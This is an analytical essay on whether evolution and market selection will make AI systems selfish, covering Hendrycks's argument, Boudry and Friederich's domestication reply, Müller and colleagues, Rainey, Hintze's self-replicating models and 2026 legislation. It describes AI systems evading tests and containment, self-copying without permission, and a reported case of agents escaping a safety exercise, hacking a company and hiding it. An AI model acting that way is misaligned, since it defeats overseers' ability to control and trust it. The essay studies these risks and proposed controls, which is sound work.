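Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that their behaviour will help to spread their own information, often in ways that harm others, whether or not they intend anything. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a program that puts people out of work but has no concept of a person. Hendrycks also counts technology that addicts its users. His critics think this definition is too broad.

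### The case for each premise

The three conditions, as the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated them, are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. AI systems vary because companies build different models and customers adapt them to different tasks. New models inherit code, data and designs from old ones, and successful models attract users and imitators. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread into a rival product without biological reproduction.

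This premise is easy to accept but doesn't establish much. Hendrycks himself says the conditions also hold for car designs, languages and musical genres, and nobody expects those to take control from humans.

To support the second premise, he imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. He also cites Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks later replaced such programs because they performed better, even though they are much harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the networks became more selfish. The two-agent example also assumes that breaking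 the law earns more than it costs in fines and lost customers.

The third premise has obvious exceptions. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without having offspring. Hendrycks considers what sustains such behaviour and doubts that it would protect people:

- Reciprocity pays only while the other side can return the favour, and a far more capable AI system would gain little from people.
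- Kin selection favours helping a relative if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. AI systems are hardly related to people at all, but they may be very similar to each other.
- Group selection favours groups that cooperate well, but groups made up only of AI systems might outperform mixed ones.
- Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths are good for people, and if AI systems act on them.

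The points about reciprocity and groups apply only once AI systems no longer need people, who for now own the computers and supply the electricity. The list also leaves out that people chose which dogs to breed, which is the main reason most dogs don't attack people.

### A hundred copies

Suppose there are 100 copies of a program, of which 10 evade people's attempts to control them and 90 are docile. The number of evasive copies grows by 20% a round and the number of docile ones by 10%, so after n rounds there are 10 × 1.2ⁿ evasive copies and 90 × 1.1ⁿ docile ones. The evasive copies become a majority when (1.2/1.1)ⁿ is greater than 9, which first happens after 26 rounds, when there are about 1,145 evasive copies and 1,073 docile ones. If a round is one generation of large AI models and companies release three generations a year, this takes almost nine years.

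Developers can change the result by deleting evasive copies after each round of growth.

| What developers do each round | Growth of evasive copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +20% | Majority after 26 rounds |
| Delete 5% of evasive copies | +14% | Majority after 62 rounds |
| Delete 10% of evasive copies | +8% | Their number grows but their share shrinks |
| Delete half of evasive copies | −40% | Fewer than one left, on average, after five rounds |
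| Delete half, but always miss one copy and its descendants | +20% for that line | Majority after 52 rounds |

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. If copies inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 for an evasive copy and 0 for a docile one, w is the average number of copies each kind leaves, w̄ is the population average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when evasive copies leave more copies than docile ones do. With no deletions, the evasive share rises by 0.009/1.11 in the first round, from 10% to about 10.8%. If developers delete half the evasive copies, w for those copies falls to 0.6 and the share drops to about 5.7%. The equation holds in both cases because it does not specify why some copies leave more descendants than others. The outcome depends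 on which traits lead to more copies, and Lewontin's conditions don't determine that.

The last two rows of the table show which mistakes developers can tolerate. Deleting more than one in twelve evasive copies shrinks the evasive share, so a test that misses half of them at random works very well, but a test that always misses the same line eventually fails, even if that line starts with a single copy.

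### Domesticated evolution

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree and places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. The clearest cases are at one end, and marginal ones are further away. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread without mutating. Empires are too, because successful ones grow but do not have offspring.

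| Dimension | Clear case of natural selection | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely changes that engineers make on purpose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

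Not every difference in the table is reassuring. Bacteria also inherit genes from sources other than their parents, and this helps drug resistance spread. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row. They think that the more that foresight guides selection, the less Darwinian the process is and the less reason there is to expect selfishness.

They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. People often kill dogs that attack someone, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient even though Lewontin's conditions held the whole time. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard AI systems have been fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, because people can breed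 fighting dogs and build AI weapons.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. His first premise uses a broad meaning that includes breeding, while his third is plausible only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores this distinction because he thinks competition forces breeders to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so that nearly all commercial AI development already "is proceeding by natural selection".

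The accusation is a fair criticism of the three-step argument. Lewontin's conditions hold equally well for spaniels, so they cannot support a conclusion about selfishness. But Hendrycks could drop the general claim about natural selection and argue only that competition will make companies breed selfish AI, in which case his argument would depend on how markets work.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with him that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate. Parasites evolved in Tierra under roughly these conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the paper for general readers, Boudry (2025) writes that working on it made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about them.

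Boudry and Friederich also think a superintelligent AI would plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That would remove one way for AI to become selfish, but people still wouldn't be in control.

### Traits that breeders cannot see

Breeders can remove only the behaviour they notice. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that societies have punished bullies for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency to bully, because many would-be bullies restrain themselves when they might get caught.

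Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI system that hides its selfishness to survive a test must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish each generation without developers noticing and responding. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone after its release, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

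This is a strong reply to stories about a scheming machine, but deception can evolve without intent. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs had no intentions, but when he tried to select against fast copying, he favoured the ones that copied fast only outside his test. The example doesn't fully support Hendrycks, because those programs already copied themselves, which AI products normally don't do.

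Boudry's point about stakes is also too strong. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and Hendrycks observes that this rewards a model for saying what the raters believe, even when they are wrong. If raters like flattery, training will strengthen it, even if the success of one flattering answer makes no difference to the copy that gave it. Later models may then inherit the flattery through the data and methods that developers reuse.

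In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's claim that competition has made AI models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want. This is evidence that companies select against the misbehaviour they can measure, but it is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that the tests miss. Volkswagen's cars, for example, did well on emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

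### Many breeders or a wild environment?

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that fierce competition can make a product safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and regulators set safety standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, partly because of strict regulation. Boudry adds that even rival governments would not want AI systems that disobey them.

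Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between nuclear reactors and AI. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, but AI has too many uses for anyone to do the same. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and that this did not make their selection blind. But one of their own examples is less comforting, because potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties although nobody had selected for poison.

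Aviation also differs from AI in who suffers when something goes wrong and whether people find out. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers and is widely reported. If an AI agent makes money for a company by breaking a rule, the harm may fall on someone else and go unnoticed. Competition should improve safety when buyers suffer from failures and can see them, but there is less reason to expect this otherwise.

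In 2026 Müller and colleagues objected that AI has no single breeder. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of a model spread when anyone can download and modify it. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replied that most crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders who did not coordinate. He thinks conflicting preferences make AI systems less likely to all evolve the same trait, such as a desire to dominate.

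That is true of traits people disagree about. If a third of customers want short answers, a third want funny ones and a third want cheap ones, no single style will win. But a trait that makes every kind of customer slower to cancel will spread in all three groups, although nobody asked for it. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. This describes a market better than deliberate breeding or natural selection does, because people make all the choices but don't have to intend the result.

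Müller and colleagues also point out that selection happens in several stages. A developer may select for docility, then platforms that use the system may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. The harm comes from human aims such as profit, and he thinks calling the product selfish adds nothing, since one could equally say that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Müller and colleagues take that idea more seriously and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more THC, the compound that makes users high.

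Part of this disagreement is about what "selfish" means. An addictive chatbot is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, because it spreads in a way that harms its users. Boudry and Friederich call an AI agent selfish only if staying in existence is one of its unconditional goals, and a chatbot can be addictive without that goal. Evidence that markets produce addictive AI is therefore not evidence that they will produce AI that resists being switched off.

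Selection for engagement could still weaken human control. Cigarettes have no goals, but they are still sold after decades of evidence that they kill people, because smokers want them and companies profit from them. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI. A system that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off, even if it has no desire to survive, because the company can't easily manage without it.

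### A simulated video platform

Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) asked in the subtitle of *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* whether evolution favours AI over humans. They simulated a platform like YouTube with 10 agents labelled AI and 20 labelled human. No people or language models took part. Each agent had a belief, represented by a whole number from 0 to 9, and a small neural network that chose which number to send as a message. Each agent could receive four messages at a time, and these could change its belief.

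An agent's fitness was its total over 50 steps of

views − λ × |belief − message|,

where λ sets the penalty for sending a message that differs from the agent's own belief. After the 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks. It treated the AI agents and two groups of 10 human agents as separate populations. The researchers could let the AI agents post more often, evolve faster and have more influence on recommendations. They could also fix the AI agents' beliefs, either wherever they started or at 0, which represented an extreme opinion.

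Without advantages, the AI agents got about a third of the views, as expected from their share of the population. With all the advantages, they got up to 84%, and up to 95% when the recommendation system gave the most weight to influence. Frequent posting and influence on recommendations had the largest effects. If views were proportional to messages, posting twice as often would raise the AI agents' share from a third to a half without evolution.

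The effects on belief depended heavily on the AI agents all pushing the same opinion.

| Condition | Human agents with belief 0 |
|---|---|
| No advantages | 5% |
| AI beliefs fixed at 0, no other advantages | 48% |
| AI beliefs fixed at 0, all other advantages | 49% |
| As above, and nobody changes whom they trust | 72% |
| As above, and each agent trusts only a few channels | 85% |

When agents learned to trust successful channels, a strong penalty for insincere messages reduced the AI agents' share of views from 38% to 30%. In a larger run with 100 AI agents and 200 human ones, their share was similar, but beliefs were spread much more evenly. The striking propaganda results may therefore depend on the small size of the simulated world.

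Bossens and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may not behave like real users and that the messages and beliefs are very simple. A more basic problem with using the simulation to test Hendrycks's argument is that each group evolved separately and kept the same number of agents, so AI agents could never replace human ones, however well they did. The researchers also supplied the advantages and the propaganda. Although the experiment does not show selfishness evolving, it shows how a platform's rules can amplify a group that already has advantages. It also supports the researchers' advice to limit posting and recommend a variety of sources.

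### Selection is not the only argument for self-preservation

People often confuse Hendrycks's argument with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Instrumental convergence requires one agent that can plan and understands its situation, but no population, inheritance or competition. Natural selection, by contrast, can favour a program that is hard to delete even if the program can't plan.

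The two arguments can also predict different behaviour. Selection can favour self-sacrifice, since a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder can help its relatives survive. Hendrycks thinks that hoarding power could similarly reduce an AI system's fitness if sharing it with similar systems would help them all spread. He expects "fitness convergence", in which AI systems that can edit their own values come to value their own spread above everything else, because those with other priorities spread less. By contrast, a robot that reasons as Russell describes values survival only as a way to get the coffee.

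Boudry finds instrumental convergence much less convincing than selection. In Quillette he calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". He thinks the goals people give AI systems are narrow and temporary, unlike the drives of animals. As evidence, he notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. But a chess program does not represent its operator or its off switch, so our ability to control it tells us little about an agent that does.

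Keeping people in charge of copying would prevent the kind of evolution that Boudry and Friederich consider dangerous, but it would not address Russell's argument, which applies even to a single robot that nobody has copied.

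## Who controls the reproduction of AI systems

Breeders can keep control of dogs partly because the traits they select, such as a curly coat, don't help a dog escape. In April 2026, Müller and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI will be different. They expect evolvable AI to emerge soon from current trends. They consider a catastrophe less likely in breeder scenarios, where people choose which systems to copy, than in ecosystem scenarios, where nobody does, but they think breeders could still lose control.

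### Breeding cleverer systems

AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape. Breeding pigs for puzzle-solving might similarly make them better at opening gates, while breeding them for fatness doesn't. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with farm animals, which became easier to control over thousands of years of breeding.

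A system can harm people without being cleverer than they are. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Harm doesn't require hostility either. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* relates the paper's example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet inhospitable to earlier life. Müller and colleagues therefore think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

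The argument about breeding concerns what a system can do, not what it will try to do. A pig that can open gates may stay in its pen if the food is there, and a cleverer AI system may also understand its instructions better. But a breeder can safely misjudge a system's inclinations only if the system is too weak to escape.

### Acquired traits and borrowed code

AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms that come from years of hammering. A developer can store what a model has learned in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and attach it to other copies. Developers can also merge the parameters of two models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance of learned traits Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who thought organisms evolved that way, and reserves "Darwinian" for selection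 among existing variants.

AI systems could borrow useful code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated species. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains how a language model might do this by predicting which functions it needs to survive and finding code that provides them.

These are good reasons to expect AI to change faster than organisms, and the changes in AI since 2020 confirm it. These reasons don't show that people will lose control, because developers can use the same shortcuts. A dog breeder who discovers a flaw needs several generations to remove it, while a company can take just a day to correct every copy it runs. The speed is dangerous mainly when there are copies the company can't correct.

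### A major transition?

In 1995, Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith gave the name "major transitions in evolution" to a few events that changed how evolution works. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, and single cells formed animals and plants. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* stresses that such events change the basis of inheritance and therefore what can evolve afterwards. For instance, genes on the same chromosome replicate together, which reduces competition between them and lets them form networks that separate genes could not.

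Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another such transition. The Brighter Side of News reports that they see three signs of this: AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges are changing how the systems inherit information, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. They also name two thresholds AI has not crossed. People still maintain the systems, and deployment decisions still limit how far the systems can evolve.

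The third sign is the weakest. Cells in an animal became parts of a larger individual because the animal reproduces as a whole. A team of agents that a company starts for one task and then shuts down has a division of labour, but it does not reproduce.

### People as mitochondria

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks the new individual could consist of people and AI together. His argument relies on what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which outside circumstances make a group reproduce as a unit before it has evolved a way to do so.

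Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates this with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Two colleagues put a mixture of both into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to fill the next 60. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixtures, both strains survived. The experimenters' procedure allowed the two strains to reproduce as a pair, which they could not do on their own.

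Rainey argues that society could do the same for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and giving each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination, and people and devices would come to depend on each other.

People might not be the dominant partner in a partnership with AI. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes after merging with another microbe. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) warns that people could end up in a similar position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Michael Hochberg, his co-author on an earlier paper, says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*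 (2025) that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of organisation.

The version with children would be extremely slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about 900 years. The software would also change too quickly for children to inherit it in any useful sense. If companies replace their models every few months, a child's device will be more like the latest product than like the parents' devices.

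Rainey's newer example of businesses avoids both problems. A company could store its routines and training methods in an AI system and copy that system to new branches, which would then recruit people to suit it. These branches could multiply within months, and markets would favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best. Managers would approve every copy, so the AI systems would not have to escape from anyone to spread.

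### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply to it, which Boudry answered on his website. The two sides disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution of AI is, though both think it would be dangerous.

Boudry holds that all AI so far has been under "total domestication". Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, selected agents using tests that people had chosen. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without permission or explicit instructions. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. The experiments undermine the word "total", because domestication means that people control reproduction. But they don't show a population evolving, which would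 require copies to keep running and be copied in turn, generation after generation.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, saying that regulators must prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that caution can also kill people. He notes that opposition to nuclear power kept more polluting fuels in use, and that several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused more often. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. His objection is strongest against rules that would slow all AI development. Because self-copying agents offer few benefits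 that other software can't provide, it is much weaker against a ban on releasing them, which he supports.

Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Boudry again replies that breeders managed without understanding genetics. But a flaw that a company overlooks in a model reaches every customer at once, unlike a bad temper that a breeder overlooks in one dog.

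Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems power over people and help them gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry answers that current language models only appear to deceive, just as they can only appear to be in love, because they imitate human writing and have no interests of their own at stake. He may be right, but the appearance of deception can be enough to defeat an overseer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and told each other that it broke their instructions. Boudry's point still matters for predicting what such agents would do next. These agents were looking for answers to an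 assignment and showed no evident drive to reproduce.

The original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, and that no AI system has such a history. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

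### Which conditions hold today

The debate is easier to judge if we check each condition for uncontrolled evolution separately.

| Condition | Do present AI systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Copying | Yes. Copying a model's file is cheap and exact, though people nearly always start the process |
| Inheritance | Yes. Copies keep all their parameters, and new versions reuse code, data and adapters |
| Variation | Yes. People adapt and merge models, and some agents rewrite their own instructions or code |
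| Selection without a human choosing | Hardly at all outside simulated worlds |

The last condition is the most important. A model does nothing while it is a file on a disk. Running it takes chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. Whoever pays can stop if the model is useless or troublesome, so people still decide which models last. To escape this selection, copies would have to obtain computing power for themselves, by stealing it or earning the money to buy it, and the copies best at this would have to leave the most descendants.

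Models that anyone can download weaken human control without removing it. The developer can't recall them, but each person who runs a copy has chosen to do so. However, one careless or malicious person could release a self-copying agent even if everyone else chose not to.

### Language models that reproduce with errors

A model that copies its own file exactly can spread, but it cannot evolve, because its copies don't vary. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) investigated whether language models could also reproduce with errors that later copies inherit. Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and they ran in a sealed environment without network access.

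The basic design resembles von Neumann's self-building machine, which both follows its description and copies it. Each model wrote out a text that was also a program for training a new model to write out the same text. Mistakes in the writing were the mutations. In the first lineage, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations inherited the text exactly, and every mutation in the other 17 was fatal. Hintze then added text that could change without breaking anything, and offspring inherited those changes.

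| What offspring inherited | Result |
|---|---|
| A text, with selection for leaving working offspring | The share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations |
| A text that included a strategy for a simple game | The strategy improved from chance level to perfect in 107 steps |
| The model's parameters, with random changes | Scores in the same game rose from 50% to only about 57–60%, and many populations died out |
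| A text, and whatever a larger model could teach | The offspring kept about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing |

Selection could therefore improve these models, but it sometimes had results that Hintze did not expect. When it favoured models that needed the fewest resources to copy, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took over. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out. Abilities that did not affect selection decayed. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start but only 84 after 300 steps.

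In 12 of the populations that inherited parameters, the models lost the ability to mutate. A change to their program disabled the line that made random alterations, and the models without mutations outcompeted the others because none of their offspring had fatal errors. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and could not adapt. Unlike any known organism, these models could reduce their mutation rate to zero, so Hintze suggests that this kind of evolution may limit itself.

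The larger model in the last row of the table had 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training one offspring took about two days on a rented chip. A better copy would still retain only about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, and producing 100 of these copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Most amateurs could not run that experiment, but a company could, since 100 such cards would finish it in about 16 days. Reproducing a leading model this way would take far more computing.

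Hintze concludes that tiny models can evolve into narrow specialists with little computation, and that large, capable models do not currently evolve this way. He did not test another route, in which a model copies its parameters exactly and then trains the copy on an inherited collection of text that changes over time. This would avoid both teaching each new model from scratch and damaging it with random changes. It also resembles the inheritance of learned improvements that Müller and colleagues expect to make AI evolution fast, so his experiments don't settle whether they are right.

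### Containment that selects for escape

Suppose people try to delete a self-copying program they have discovered on many machines, but miss some copies. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, say imperfect containment is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", just as using antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria.

Suppose 1% of a million copies have an inherited difference that makes them harder to find, and each sweep misses half of these resistant copies and 5% of the others.

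| | Resistant copies | Other copies | Resistant share | Copies the sweep deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% | |
| After one sweep | 5,000 | 49,500 | 9% | 95% |
| After two sweeps | 2,500 | 2,475 | 50% | 91% |
| After three sweeps | 1,250 | 124 | 91% | 72% |

Resistant copies are ten times as likely to survive, so each sweep multiplies their ratio to the others by ten. A fourth sweep would delete only about 54% of the copies. This shift doesn't require new mutations, because the resistant copies existed at the start. Even a program that always copies itself exactly could become harder to remove this way, as long as several versions of it were in circulation.

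But the sweeps also reduced a million copies to fewer than 1,400. The program's survival depends on how much it grows between sweeps, which the table leaves out. If each copy becomes g copies before the next sweep, the number of resistant copies is multiplied by 0.5 × g each round, and the number of ordinary copies by 0.05 × g. When g is less than 2, both kinds die out. When g is between 2 and 20, the ordinary copies disappear and the resistant ones multiply. Imperfect containment can therefore succeed if people delete copies faster than the program replaces them.

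A second detection method would help if resistance to the first gave no protection against the second. If the second method also missed only 5% of copies, 2.5% of the resistant copies would survive both, and g would have to exceed 40 for them to multiply. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason.

Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, but he expects an arms race, not the end of the world. He calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment". They have been spreading since the 1980s among machines that now number in the billions. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before a catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down badly behaved ones.

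This record is good evidence that self-copying software is not automatically catastrophic. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because people write new viruses and a virus can't study a defence and plan a way round it. But viruses are harder to fight in one respect, because they are small enough to hide almost anywhere, whereas Hintze thinks a current large model needs so much computing power that its spread would be easy to detect.

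Boudry also argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. This is partly because parasites and predators need the species they feed on. A competitor for the same resources doesn't need its rivals, and the cyanobacteria that changed the atmosphere did not depend on the organisms they displaced. Boudry acknowledges that people drove several large animals to extinction, but he argues that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people, so its opponents would be far more capable than mammoths. This is reassuring only if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain under human control.

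### Proposed controls

Müller and colleagues propose to interrupt evolution at each stage. To control copying, they want a person to approve any action by which an AI system would deploy or host itself. To control inheritance, they would treat model variants as genetic material, recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them before reuse. They also want routine tests that penalise deception, so that selection works against it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete".

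Meeting that last demand for complete control would be very disruptive, because nobody can supervise every copy of a model that anyone may download. Developers would have to stop releasing such models, which many companies and researchers depend on. The demand is also stricter than the containment example requires, since slowing reproduction enough can eliminate a population. Testing for deception has the weakness Ofria discovered when his programs evolved to behave differently under test.

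Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until they can measure it. They want an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
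- whether it can change them
- whether anything selects among the versions, such as test scores, market success or evading controls
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or the workings of an institution

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry. They could release an agent only if it had passed shutdown tests and met conditions such as being unable to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

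This proposal is more practical than a demand for total control because it focuses on systems that could form a lineage. However, Rana and Singh's conditions are mostly yes-or-no, and they don't say how much of each property is too much. Their fourth property also includes selection by test scores, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would have it even though people chose its tests. A regulator would still have to ask who controls the selection.

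### Bills in Congress

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a wide range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and people who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

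Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". That objection has some force because the ban also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach human-level abilities.

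The bill may also be too narrow to address the risks of AI evolution. Its definitions are based on what a system can do, but Müller and colleagues think a self-copying system could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The new agency would monitor leading systems for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention self-copying. Another House bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would fund research into detecting and preventing self-replication and self-preservation in AI, according to Rep. Sherman's office. It would not require companies to use the resulting methods.

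Reason also reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be hard to define, because AI already writes most of the code at some of the companies that develop it. Banning any AI contribution to a successor would stop much of the industry's ordinary work, but if the ban covered only fully automatic development, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. Self-improvement also differs from reproduction, since a system could redesign itself on a single computer without copying itself.
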